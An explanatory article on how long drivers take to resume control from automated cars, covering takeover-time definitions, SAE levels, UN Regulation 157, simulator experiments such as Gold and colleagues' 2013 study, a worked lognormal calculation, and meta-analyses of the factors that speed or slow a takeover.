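# How long people take to resume control from automation: takeover time, vigilance and supervisory control

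## What happens between an alert and a human decision

Takeover time is the time a person takes to resume control of a task from an automated system. Most of the research concerns cars that drive themselves for part of a journey, but takeovers also happen in cockpits, power station control rooms and other settings where a machine handles the routine work and a person stands by to do the rest. The measured time depends partly on what counts as resuming control, because a person can touch the controls before understanding what is going on.

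Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 120 km/h while its driver reads a book. Three hundred metres ahead, a load shed by a lorry blocks the lane. The car's sensors detect the load, but its software cannot drive round it. The car issues a takeover request, which is a chime and a dashboard message telling the driver to take over. The car covers about 33 metres every second, so at a constant speed it will reach the load nine seconds after the chime.

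### The timeline

In those nine seconds the driver has to put the book down, find out what is wrong and respond. The table lists the moments in one plausible order, but the driver may also understand the problem before first moving the wheel.

| Moment | In the example | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| System limit | The sensors register the load | The automation cannot carry on as before |
| Takeover request | The chime sounds | Takeover time and time budget both start |
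| Eyes on the road | The driver looks up from the book | The driver can begin to see the problem |
| Hands on the wheel | The driver takes hold of it | The driver is physically ready |
| First input | The driver deliberately brakes or steers | Takeover time ends |
| Understanding | The driver grasps that the lane has closed and a van is coming up alongside | A sound decision becomes possible |
| Stable driving | The car is moving smoothly past the load, or has stopped | The handover is complete |
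| Deadline | Nine seconds after the chime | The time budget ends |

Takeover time runs from the takeover request, or from the critical event itself if there is no request, to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), which reviews 100 articles, starts from an international standard that ends the interval at "the start of manual driving". Some researchers take this phrase to mean the moment the driver is physically ready, for instance with both hands back on the wheel. Others take it to mean the first meaningful input, usually a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal beyond 10%. Liang and colleagues prefer the meaningful input because they consider moving the hands to the wheel closer to a reflex.

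Steering past the 2-degree threshold shows that the driver has acted, but not whether the driver had a reason. A startled driver who wrenches the wheel also passes it, so their term "conscious" seems too strong for this input.

The time budget is the time from the alert until the automation reaches its limit or a collision would occur. Liang and colleagues propose that designers build it from two parts:

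time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The takeover buffer is the time the system allows beyond what its designer expects the driver to need to take over. If the designer expected the reader in the example to need four seconds (an invented figure), the buffer would be five seconds.

The nine-second time budget also depends on what the car is designed to do after the chime. If it slows by 1 metre per second every second, it takes nearly eleven seconds to reach the load. If it slows at twice that rate, it stops about 20 metres short of the load, but is then standing in a live motorway lane with traffic behind it.

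### Acting and understanding

The driver's first input and a sound decision are different end points. The driver needs a foot on the pedal to brake, but also needs to know about the van to choose between braking and moving into the next lane.

Researchers call this kind of knowledge situation awareness. Most of the field uses Mica Endsley's 1995 definition, which is perceiving what is around, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. The reader who looks up may perceive boxes on the road straight away, take a moment longer to understand that they are not moving, and only then work out that the van will be alongside in two seconds. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, argue that to monitor properly, a driver must understand how the situation will develop as well as pay attention.

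The same paper precisely defines "out of the loop," a phrase that engineers had long used loosely. A 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, one of the earliest places the phrase appears, does not define it. The loop is the cycle of sensing what a process is doing and acting to correct it. For Merat and colleagues, a driver who controls the car and monitors the situation is in the loop, while one who only monitors is on the loop. A driver who is neither controlling the car nor following the situation closely is out of the loop, as the reader is when the chime sounds. The paper treats these as levels of engagement along a continuum.

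Their definition also counts someone as out of the loop if they have physical control of the car but are not monitoring the situation. A driver can therefore grab the wheel and turn it past the 2-degree threshold, which ends the takeover time as researchers measure it, and still be out of the loop.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. During a takeover request, taking hold of the wheel switches the system off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive. The car can confirm this from the driver's gaze at the road ahead or the mirrors, or from head movement directed towards the driving task. These signs are better evidence of attention than a hand on the wheel, but no sensor in the regulation measures whether the driver has understood the situation.

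### Levels of driving automation

Whether the driver should have been reading depends on the kind of automation. The usual classification comes from the engineering body SAE International. Its current version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels, numbered 0 to 5. At Level 0 the person does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed.

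A Level 2 system controls both steering and speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and deal with anything the system misses. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, sums up the driver's role as "You drive, you monitor". A Level 3 system performs the whole driving task in the conditions its manufacturer designed it for, such as a traffic jam on a motorway. The driver may do something else but must respond to a takeover request. A Level 4 system also works only in limited conditions, but it can bring the car to a safe stop without anyone's help. A Level 5 system can do so wherever a typically skilled person could drive.

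SAE International compares the Level 3 driver to someone who notices a fire alarm when it rings without having monitored it beforehand. The driver has to be receptive in this sense at Level 3, but has to keep watch at Level 2. In a July interview about the revision of the levels, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) reported that the drafters wanted "a very bright line" between Levels 0 to 2 and Levels 3 to 5, and that there is no such thing as an intermediate "Level 2-Plus".

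The levels describe what the designer intends, not what the driver is doing. Under the taxonomy, a driver who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still responsible for taking over. The United Nations regulation addresses this problem by requiring the car to check that the driver is available. The car must detect at least two different signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, each within the past 30 seconds. Otherwise it starts a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request.

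At Levels 4 and 5 a person may still take over, but safety doesn't depend on their doing so. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (June 2026) reported that a UN forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems.

### Three kinds of handover

The motorway example is an announced handover, in which the machine detects its limit, issues an alert and keeps working for a while. SAE International expects a Level 3 system to go on driving for "at least several seconds" after the request. The United Nations regulation requires the system to keep operating and to step up the warning within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the system begins a stopping manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the request unless there is a severe failure. This manoeuvre is the fallback, the action the machine takes if no human responds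 in time.

How much warning the driver gets depends on whether the event is planned. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the regulation requires the car to issue the request early enough that it can still stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond. For an unplanned event, such as a load falling from a truck, the car issues the request when it detects the event, so the warning time depends on the sensors and the road. In the example, the car would reach the load in nine seconds at constant speed, before the ten-second mark. The regulation relies here on emergency braking, which the car must begin once avoiding the collision would require braking at 5 metres per second squared or more. At 120 km/h, the car reaches this point about 110 metres from the load, a little under six seconds after the chime.

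Inagaki (2018), in *レベル 3 の自動運転*, a Japanese text on Level 3 driving, points out that the system issues a takeover request on the assumption that the driver will notice it promptly, understand the situation correctly and then take control. If time runs out while the driver is still working out what to do, a system that simply switches off leaves nobody in control of the car. A compulsory fallback stop would prevent this, but the SAE taxonomy mentions one only as something a Level 3 car may have, because a taxonomy imposes no requirements.

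A silent failure comes with no alert, so the driver must notice it unaided. For example, a Level 2 car may start to drift because its camera mistakes a repair seam in the asphalt for a lane marking. The takeover interval begins when the car goes wrong and includes the time the driver takes to notice, which an announced handover largely removes. Good automation can make noticing harder. Bocharov (2021), in slides on the risks of Level 2 systems, describes two ways for such a system to be unsafe. It can be so poor that the driver must constantly intervene, or so good that the driver stops supervising and is not available when needed.

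Even at Level 3, some vehicle faults also occur without a takeover request. SAE International gives the examples of a tyre blow-out and a broken suspension component, and expects the driver to respond to both. The driver can usually feel these faults through the seat and the steering, but a misread lane marking may give no physical sign until the car has left its lane.

In the remaining kind of handover, the machine requests approval and the person never takes the controls. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless Level 4 vehicle stops because it detects an object that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. A machine can also keep operating while it waits for approval. For example, a car behind a slow lorry might propose overtaking but stay in its lane until the driver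 agrees.

The relevant time here is how long the person needs to understand the machine's question and answer it. Takeover time in the strict sense does not apply, because the person does not steer or brake. How much harm a slow answer does depends on what the machine does while it waits. Following a lorry for another minute does very little harm, and neither does standing still in a quiet side street. Standing still in the middle lane of a motorway, however, may be more dangerous than acting on either possible answer.

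### Supervision and deference

The remote assistant's job is a form of supervisory control, in which a computer controls a process and a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. The engineer Thomas Sheridan developed the best-known models of supervisory control. A Level 2 driver is also a supervisor, and Merat and colleagues describe the change from physical controller to supervisor as a fundamental shift in the driver's role. Supervisors mostly watch and occasionally have to act. When they intervene, they need time to catch up because they were not handling the process a moment earlier.

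A machine defers when it leaves a decision to a human instead of making it itself, and cars already do this to different degrees. SAE International expects a Level 3 system to give up control when the driver asks for it, partly because the driver may have noticed a fault that the system does not monitor. A Level 4 or 5 system may delay. For example, it may hand over gradually in a tight curve, as the driver's steering shows full engagement, or leave a tightly spaced convoy before handing over. The United Nations regulation also lets a car in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre postpone switching off until the danger of collision has passed. There are reasonable arguments both for handing over on request and for delaying, since the driver may have information the system lacks but may not yet be ready to drive.

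The length of the interval decides whether human authority over a machine has any practical effect. A person's decision can change the outcome only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the outcome is fixed

Suppose the reader in the example wants to steer round the load and needs seven seconds to check the next lane and the van. If the car has held its speed, emergency braking begins before the seven seconds are up. The driver still has the right to choose, but in practice the engineers who wrote the braking rule have already made the choice. A quicker response does not necessarily help. A driver who swerves after two seconds without having seen the van responds in time, but without the information needed to judge whether the swerve is safe.

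The remote assistant is in a much better position, because a stationary vehicle can wait until someone has looked properly at the bag. The assistant has real authority, but waiting for a decision delays other road users. Whether a machine should wait depends on how likely a useful answer is to arrive and on what happens in the meantime.

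## From the alert to the first steering or braking input

Most measurements of takeover time come from driving simulators. The simulated car drives itself while the driver does something else, an alert sounds, and a computer records when the driver moves the steering wheel or a pedal. The results vary widely. Drivers in one well-known experiment braked two to three seconds after the alert on average, while the slowest response in another took almost 26 seconds. The two teams gave their drivers very different instructions and stopped timing at different points.

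### Five or seven seconds before a crash scene

In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) studied how early a car must warn a driver who has stopped paying attention. They put 32 BMW employees, with a mean age of 28, in a moving simulator where the car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. At intervals the drivers did a standard visual task, half on a hand-held tablet and half on a screen in the centre console. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and that they could ignore the road unless the car issued a takeover request. After about 14 minutes, while the driver was doing the task, a tone sounded and an icon lit up on the dashboard.

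A vehicle in front hid a crash in the right-hand lane, then swerved aside just as the warning tone sounded. The driver could brake to a stop or move into the empty middle lane. At the tone, half the drivers were 5 seconds (about 167 metres) from the crash, and the other half were 7 seconds (about 233 metres) away. A separate group of 17 people drove the same route manually and got no warning tone. Each person took part in only one condition, because practice would have sped up later responses.

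The researchers recorded when the driver's eyes left the task, when they first reached the road, when a hand touched the wheel and when the driver first steered or braked deliberately. They also timed the first glance at the left mirror and the first use of the indicator. On average, each of these came later in the group that had 7 seconds.

The researchers set the 2-degree steering and 10% braking thresholds that many others have since copied. They reasoned that a smaller turn of the wheel only steadies the car and that a lighter press of the brake pedal hardly slows it. The table gives the means, with standard deviations (a measure of how widely the drivers differed) in brackets.

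| | 5 s warning | 7 s warning |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s (0.34) | 3.10 s (0.66) |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s (0.66) | 3.65 s (1.33) |
| Peak acceleration after automation | 6.81 m/s² (3.29) | 5.67 m/s² (3.94) |
| Peak acceleration when driving by hand | 2.89 m/s² (1.52) | 1.78 m/s² (0.46) |

According to the paper's text, drivers first braked about one second before they first steered, but the mean times it reports differ by only 0.2 seconds in one group and 0.55 in the other. Liang and colleagues list mean times of 2.10 and 2.89 seconds for the first input of either kind. By these figures, drivers given two extra seconds took about 0.8 seconds longer to act, which left them about 1.2 more seconds for the manoeuvre.

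Peak acceleration, which combines braking and swerving, indicates how close the tyres came to losing grip. Drivers taking over from automation reached more than twice the peak acceleration of manual drivers with a 5-second warning, and about three times as much with a 7-second warning. In the 5-second group, three drivers stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority in either automated group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so some of these successful takeovers could have ended in collisions if a car had been in the blind spot.

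Lack of time does not fully explain the harsh manoeuvres. Drivers taking over with 7 seconds' warning had more time left after their first input than manual drivers with 5 seconds, yet they manoeuvred about twice as hard. Gold and colleagues conclude that the two extra seconds could not make up for having been out of the loop.

However, the automated group was looking at a screen and the manual group at the road, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of automation from that of distraction. The samples were also small. The researchers analysed 28 of the 32 automated drivers, leaving out four because the crash had already caught their attention, and only 13 of the manual drivers. Five of those 13 were in the 5-second condition, and one of the five moved 3.7 seconds before the crash came into view, perhaps by accident. Excluding that driver raises the mean response time of the five from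 0.24 to 1.23 seconds.

### The same request without a deadline

Drivers in the BMW simulator had to act within seconds or crash. Many handovers on real motorways will be routine, such as when the car approaches its exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, found little research on these handovers and timed 26 drivers making them in a stationary simulator, at 70 mph (113 km/h) in moderate traffic.

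Each person took one automated drive while monitoring the system and another while reading a magazine. Every 30 to 45 seconds, the car used an icon and a recorded voice either to ask the driver to take over or to offer to resume driving. There was no obstacle ahead and no time limit. Eriksson's doctoral thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (2017), describes the experiment in detail, including the instruction that drivers comply only when they felt safe doing so.

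Reading a magazine slowed the median takeover by about a second and a half, from 4.57 seconds for drivers who were monitoring to 6.06 seconds. Times varied widely in both conditions, from 1.98 to 25.75 seconds without the magazine and from 3.18 to 20.99 seconds with it. The range people usually quote from this experiment, roughly 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, comes entirely from drivers who were not reading, so reading cannot explain the longest delay.

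A driver who takes 25 seconds when nothing is wrong may be waiting for a gap in the traffic, or may see no reason to hurry. These times show when people chose to take over, which may be much later than they could have. But the experiment probably also made people quicker than they would be on the road. Each drive included about a dozen takeovers, so the drivers expected another request within a minute or two, unlike someone who has been reading undisturbed for an hour.

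The two experiments differed in urgency, how much practice the drivers had, what the researchers told them and which action counted as taking over, so the difference in results cannot safely be attributed to urgency alone.

### Where the clock stops

Eriksson and Stanton's drivers changed modes by pressing a button on a tablet in the centre console. In the BMW simulator, drivers had to turn the wheel or press the brake, which switched the automation off immediately. Pressing a button is a different movement, and a driver may want to look around first.

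One set of drives shows how much the choice of end point can matter. Li, Blythe and colleagues (2018), in *Investigation of older driver's take-over control performance in highly automated vehicles*, had 37 drivers aged 20 to 35 read aloud from a tablet until the car detected a stationary vehicle 20 seconds ahead. They timed three moments after the takeover request:

| End point | Mean time |
|---|---|
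| Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 2.21 s |
| First deliberate steering or pedal input | 3.61 s |
| Indicator on for the lane change | 11.53 s |

A researcher could call any of these the time people need to resume control, but the longest is five times the shortest. The indicator time partly reflects the weather, because each person drove in clear conditions, rain, snow and fog. In the fog, drivers could see only about 100 metres, so they could not yet see the stationary vehicle when the request came.

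Even researchers who agree to time the first input define it differently. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that some counted any input on the wheel or pedals, while others used the 2-degree and 10% thresholds. One team used the angular acceleration of the steering wheel. Li and colleagues counted the accelerator as well as the brake, so speeding up first would end the measured takeover time under their definition but not under Gold and colleagues'. Wintersberger, Green and Riener, in *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, point to an SAE rule under which a 5% change in pedal position counts as an overt response, so the same press registers slightly sooner than with a 10% threshold. These differences probably amount to fractions of a second, far less than the gap between touching the wheel and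 signalling a lane change. Wintersberger and colleagues also note that few studies include the time a driver needs to regain full situation awareness.

Takeover time can also be measured to the moment the automation switches off, but on real roads this often comes after the driver's first input. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 6,206 takeovers from Level 2 systems. In 65.6% of those that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged. A vehicle log that records only when the mode changes would therefore date most of these takeovers too late.

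The start of the interval can be ambiguous too. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues excluded, the obstacle came into view three seconds before the alert, so nobody can tell which one the driver responded to. Gold and colleagues avoided this problem by revealing the crash and sounding the tone at the same time. Most takeovers from Level 2 systems have no takeover request, so the researcher has to decide when the critical event began.

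The term "takeover time" is also used inconsistently. In most of the literature, a long takeover time means that the driver was slow to respond. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* instead uses the term for the interval between the driver's intervention and the collision, which is the part of the time budget left after the driver has acted, so a longer time is better.

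### Slow responses and missing ones

Most takeover times are short, with a long tail of slow ones, because nobody can respond in much less than half a second but a response can easily take ten or twenty seconds. This right skew pulls the mean above the median, by about 12% in the 14 studies where Zhang and colleagues could compare the two.

They also found a strong correlation (0.82) between the mean and standard deviation of takeover time across 397 sets of results, so where the average response is slow, individual responses usually vary more. A designer who adds the same buffer to the mean takeover time in every condition will therefore tend to leave more drivers short of time in the slow conditions.

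Two conditions can have nearly the same mean takeover time but very different spreads. Eriksson reviewed 25 earlier papers, including an experiment by Belderbos in which drivers had a time budget of 10 seconds. Two of its conditions had means of 5.86 and 5.87 seconds, but the standard deviation was 1.57 seconds in one and 4.01 seconds in the other. A 10-second warning would suit far more people in the condition with the smaller spread.

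Average takeover times leave out some of the slowest drivers, because a driver who has not reacted when the car reaches the obstacle has no takeover time to record. Zhang and colleagues point out that published means are therefore too low. Suppose 19 of 20 drivers respond after three seconds on average and the other one drives into the obstacle. The reported mean is 3.0 seconds, well within a 7-second time budget, although 5% of the drivers crashed. A better analysis would record the missing response as "longer than 7 seconds", as medical researchers do with the survival times of patients who are still alive when a trial ends.

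Analysts sometimes discard long takeover times even when they are genuine. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) trains a prediction model on mean times that Zhang and colleagues had collected, but excludes the longest, 19.79 seconds, as an outlier. That mean came from an experiment in which the car counted down for 60 seconds, so the drivers did not need to hurry. Excluding it may well improve predictions for urgent takeovers, but it leaves no mean above 8.7 seconds in the training data.

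For safety, the slowest takeover times matter more than the average, because a driver who needs nine seconds is still at risk when the average is three. Wintersberger and colleagues recommend looking at the maximum or a high percentile, meaning the time within which a stated share of drivers respond. In the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety*, Stanton says the challenge for designers is to accommodate the full range of response times.

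No practical warning will cover everyone. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a driver asleep at the wheel. They also caution that their pooled means cannot show how likely a crash is or how much warning would be safe. A designer can make the warning long enough for a chosen percentage of drivers, but the car still needs a fallback for the rest.

### A worked example

Li and colleagues' young drivers took 3.61 seconds on average to make their first input, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. Estimating how many would miss a deadline from these two numbers requires assuming a shape for the distribution. A normal distribution does not fit, because it would place about 2% of the responses before the alert.

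A lognormal distribution is a more plausible choice. The logarithm of the time then follows a bell curve, so all times are positive and the tail stretches to the right. *Real-Time Estimation of the Distribution of Brake Response Times* (2014) cites several studies in which a lognormal distribution fitted drivers' reaction times well. Using it for takeover times is still an assumption, because braking in ordinary driving is a different task from taking over from automation.

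With m for the mean and s for the standard deviation, the two parameters of the curve are

σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) = ln(1 + 1.79²/3.61²) = 0.220, so σ = 0.469

μ = ln(m) − σ²/2 = 1.284 − 0.110 = 1.174

The median and the upper percentiles follow from them:

median = e^μ = 3.2 s

95th percentile = e^(μ + 1.645σ) = 7.0 s

99th percentile = e^(μ + 2.326σ) = 9.6 s

The share of drivers who have not acted by time t is

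P(T > t) = 1 − Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)

where Φ is the standard bell curve's cumulative probability. For a 7-second budget the expression in brackets is 1.65, and about 5% of drivers miss the deadline. For a 10-second budget it is 2.41, and about 0.8% miss it. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put only 0.02% of drivers beyond 10 seconds, so the assumed shape changes that answer more than fortyfold.

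The fitted curve's mean is about 12% above its median, which matches the difference Zhang and colleagues found in real data. This supports the assumption near the centre of the curve, but the far tail of real takeover times could still be heavier or lighter than the curve's.

The same calculation shows that the mean is a poor guide to how many drivers respond late. In clear weather, the young drivers averaged 3.09 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.89, and the fitted curve puts about 0.1% of them beyond 7 seconds. In fog, they averaged 4.24 seconds with a standard deviation of 2.52, and the estimated share beyond 7 seconds is about 12%.

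These percentages are not forecasts for a car that gives 7 seconds' warning, because the drivers had 20 seconds and Gold and colleagues' results suggest that people act sooner when they have less time. But a first input just before the deadline is too late to avoid the hazard. If the manoeuvre takes 3 seconds (an invented figure), a driver given 7 seconds' warning must begin within 4 seconds, and about a third of the responses on the fitted curve come later than that.

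Direct measurement would be better than a fitted curve, but it requires far more drivers than most experiments have. Gold and colleagues, for example, analysed 13 people in their 7-second condition. Even if 20% of all drivers would fail to respond within a given time, about one in 18 groups of that size would include no such driver.

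## What makes drivers respond faster or slower

Much of the variation in takeover time comes from the driver's circumstances. The fullest account, by Zhang and colleagues, covers 520 mean takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These means average 2.72 seconds and range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The time available, the type of alert, previous practice and what the driver is holding all make a clear difference.

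### Three analyses of the same studies

Zhang and colleagues first compared pairs of conditions from the same experiment, such as drivers with and without a tablet in their hands. Since the rest of the experiment stayed the same, the tablet probably caused any difference. When at least four studies had made the same comparison, they averaged the differences, which gave them 21 averages.

They then looked across all the studies for correlations between mean takeover time and 18 features of the experiments, such as the drivers' average age. This uses far more data, but the experiments differ in many ways at once. For example, groups that had to choose between braking and steering took 2.66 seconds on average, compared with 3.43 seconds for groups that only had to keep the car steady in its lane. A harder decision is unlikely to make people faster, but experimenters tended to put the hard decisions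 in urgent situations, and urgency makes people act sooner.

Finally, they fitted a regression model, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. It also allows for some studies producing longer times than others for unknown reasons.

Urgency and handheld devices had a substantial effect in all three analyses. This agreement strengthens the evidence because each analysis is prone to different errors. A chance result in four small experiments is unlikely to reappear across 520 means, and differences between laboratories cannot distort a comparison made within a single laboratory. However, the analyses share the same studies, and only five of those used a real car. If simulators distort an effect, all three analyses could be wrong about it.

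### The largest effects

The table gives the main results of the comparisons within studies. An asterisk marks those with five or fewer studies behind them.

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert with no task* | +1.19 s |
| Traffic instead of an empty road* | +0.49 s |
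| Visual task with hands free instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Driver can anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound instead of a visual-only alert* | −1.41 s |
| Vibration instead of a visual-only alert* | −1.41 s |

None of the results with an asterisk could have reached statistical significance. Even five studies would all point the same way by luck 1 time in 16, which is more often than the researchers' threshold of 1 in 20.

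The average also understates the danger of a visual-only alert, because a few drivers miss it for a long time. Jarosch, Gold and colleagues, in *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, describe an experiment in which distracted drivers did not reliably notice such an alert. It took 20.1 seconds for 95% of drivers to respond, compared with 5.6 seconds in the other condition. They recommend alerts that combine several senses.

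More elaborate alerts do not seem to make drivers respond much faster. Zhang and colleagues found that alerts indicating where the hazard was did not shorten the mean takeover time, though they may help drivers understand the problem.

### A formula for the average response

The regression model gives a formula for the mean takeover time T, in seconds:

ln T = 1.0620 + 0.2850 (Level 3 or above) − 0.2129 (sound alert) − 0.1801 (vibration alert) + 0.0975 (visual task) + 0.2310 (handheld device) − 0.4658 (high urgency) − 0.2193 (medium urgency) + 0.1821 (other road users to consider)

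Each bracket equals 1 if its condition applies and 0 otherwise. Urgency is high if a collision is at most 8 seconds away or the experimenter told drivers to respond as fast as possible. It is medium if the collision is 8 to 15 seconds away, and low if it is more than 15 seconds away or no collision is expected. The full model also has terms for missing information and for unexplained differences between studies.

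The researchers' baseline is a Level 3 car with a sound alert, a visual task on a fixed screen, high urgency and no other road users to consider:

ln T = 1.0620 + 0.2850 − 0.2129 + 0.0975 − 0.4658 = 0.7658, so T = e^0.7658 = 2.15 s

If the driver is holding the device, 0.2310 is added:

T = e^(0.7658 + 0.2310) = 2.71 s

If urgency is also low, the −0.4658 drops out:

T = e^(0.9968 + 0.4658) = 4.32 s

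Because the formula uses logarithms, each condition changes the takeover time by a percentage, not a fixed number of seconds. A handheld device always adds 26%, which is 0.56 seconds when urgency is high and 0.89 seconds when it is low.

The formula can also be applied to the driver reading a book on the motorway. The load is nine seconds away, so urgency is medium, and the driver has to consider the van. If the book counts as a handheld device, the formula gives e^1.4254, or about 4.2 seconds.

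That figure is a group average, and groups differ because of factors not in the formula, which may include driving speed, alert loudness and fatigue. The model's term for unexplained differences between studies is more than three times as large as its term for variation within studies.

### Ability and motivation

Drivers take longer to resume control when they have more time available to do so (a larger time budget). In an earlier review, Eriksson and Stanton found that the most common time budgets were 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds, with mean takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds respectively. On average, drivers used 38% to 51% of the available time. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) also found that takeover time increased with the time budget in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, a review of 36 simulator papers.

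To explain this, Zhang and colleagues use a distinction from Summala's 2000 review of braking in ordinary driving, between a driver's ability to respond quickly and the motivation to do so. Drivers who can respond quickly may not be motivated to, because "it is not always necessary to react as soon as possible". If they have time to spare, they may check the mirrors or adjust their seating position before they take over.

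Drivers who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, which is probably close to the limit of their ability. In another experiment, with the 60-second countdown described earlier, the mean was 19.8 seconds. Measured takeover time therefore depends partly on the time budget the experimenter chose. A designer who gives drivers two more seconds should expect them to use some of that time before they act, as they did in Gold and colleagues' experiment.

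Motivation to finish another task can also delay drivers, even when they need to take over quickly. Jarosch and colleagues describe an experiment that paid drivers for each typing task they completed. The takeover request came when they had only a few characters left to type and a sharp bend was eight seconds away. Drivers carried on with about 70% of the tasks and took over with only one hand on the wheel. In another experiment, blanking the screen at the moment of the request shortened reaction times.

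### What the driver was doing

Some delays are physical, and motivation cannot remove them. Full hands, for example, delay steering more than braking, because drivers brake with their feet. In one of the simulator experiments that Jarosch and colleagues review, drivers sorted shapes inside a bag and had to pull their hands out before they could steer. They took about 0.7 seconds longer than drivers without a task, but the delay disappeared when they had to brake instead of change lanes. In another experiment, drivers read on either a mounted or a handheld tablet. Holding the tablet raised the mean time from 2.25 to 2.8 seconds when drivers had to steer, but only from 2.9 to 3.1 seconds when they had to brake.

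Posture also affects response time. On real roads, drivers who had turned round to search a bag on the back seat took 5.1 seconds on average to respond, compared with 3 to 3.6 seconds for drivers whose tasks did not make them turn.

Occupying drivers' hands delays takeover more than occupying their eyes, according to *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities’ Characteristics on Takeover Performance* (Shi and Bengler, 2022), a meta-analysis of Level 3 experiments. Having to put something away lengthened takeover time by 0.63 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread among drivers), while a visual task lengthened it by 0.33 compared with a non-visual one. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (2024), which pools 42 papers, likewise reports longer delays from tasks that occupy the eyes, mind and hands than from tasks that occupy only the eyes and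 mind.

The evidence on purely mental tasks is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that these tasks had no significant effect on takeover time. In one experiment that Jarosch and colleagues review, drivers on a phone call braked sooner than drivers with no task. A demanding task may both distract drivers from the road and keep them alert.

A non-driving task can make a takeover worse without making it slower. Jarosch and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers who had been watching a video or reading the news on a fixed screen took over as quickly as drivers with no task, but then steered less well. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2020) pooled 51 experiments and examined both the timing and quality of takeovers. It found that non-driving tasks impaired takeovers, particularly tasks that make the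 same demands on the driver as driving does.

### Practice and age

Drivers were about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. This probably lowers the published averages, because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in more than one condition. The overall mean of 2.72 seconds is therefore likely too low for a driver whose first takeover request comes after months of uneventful driving.

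Drivers also respond faster when they expect a problem. Soares and colleagues describe an experiment without takeover requests in which one group of drivers encountered a known limit of the system and another encountered an unforeseen malfunction. Those who encountered the known limit had spent more time looking at the road beforehand and took over sooner.

The effect of age is unclear. Older people are slower in simple reaction tests, but Zhang and colleagues found no consistent difference in takeover times in six studies that compared younger and older drivers, even though most had age gaps of more than 40 years. Across all the studies, older groups had somewhat longer takeover times (a correlation of 0.22), but age had no significant effect in the regression model. Recruitment may partly explain the correlation, because universities often test students in simple simulators, while companies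 with advanced simulators tend to recruit middle-aged drivers.

Older drivers may compensate for slower reactions by taking over promptly even when they do not have to, or by becoming less absorbed in other tasks. This would fit the distinction between ability and motivation. Liang and colleagues also report that older drivers took longer in one study, while another found no significant difference.

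Older drivers may take over less well than younger drivers even if their average times are similar. In one experiment that Soares and colleagues review, non-driving tasks kept younger drivers from getting drowsy and did not impair their takeovers. The same tasks did not reduce older drivers' drowsiness and made their takeovers worse. Researchers have tested few people over 80.

### Where the reviews disagree

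A later review from Athens, by Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis, contradicts some of these results. It analysed 51 studies of Level 2 and Level 3 driving, according to a summary by NRSO, the road safety observatory of the National Technical University of Athens. Like Zhang and colleagues, Sekadakis and Yannis found that takeover requests shorten takeover times and that longer time budgets lengthen them. However, they estimated that each extra second of time budget lengthens takeover time by only 1.8%, so ten extra seconds would add about 20%.

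The two reviews report opposite effects of urgency. Sekadakis and Yannis found that takeover times were 36.7% longer with urgent requests, whereas Zhang and colleagues' formula predicts times 37% shorter at high urgency than at low urgency. The two teams may define urgency differently. Zhang and colleagues classified the situation, mainly by the time left before a collision, but "urgent" can also describe an insistent alert. If both teams mean the situation, Zhang and colleagues' result is more credible, because Sekadakis and Yannis also found that drivers with less time respond sooner.

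The reviews also disagree about traffic. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, takeover time is 20% longer when drivers have to consider other road users, and they suggest that drivers need the extra time to look around. Sekadakis and Yannis found that takeover times fell by 10.8% with each step from free-flowing to heavy traffic, probably because heavy traffic makes drivers more attentive. Both explanations could be right, since drivers in heavy traffic may watch the road more before the alert and have more to check after it.

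According to the human factors website Visual Expert, such conflicts are a basic problem of meta-analysis. Pooling studies with different methods and definitions can hide details that affect the result.

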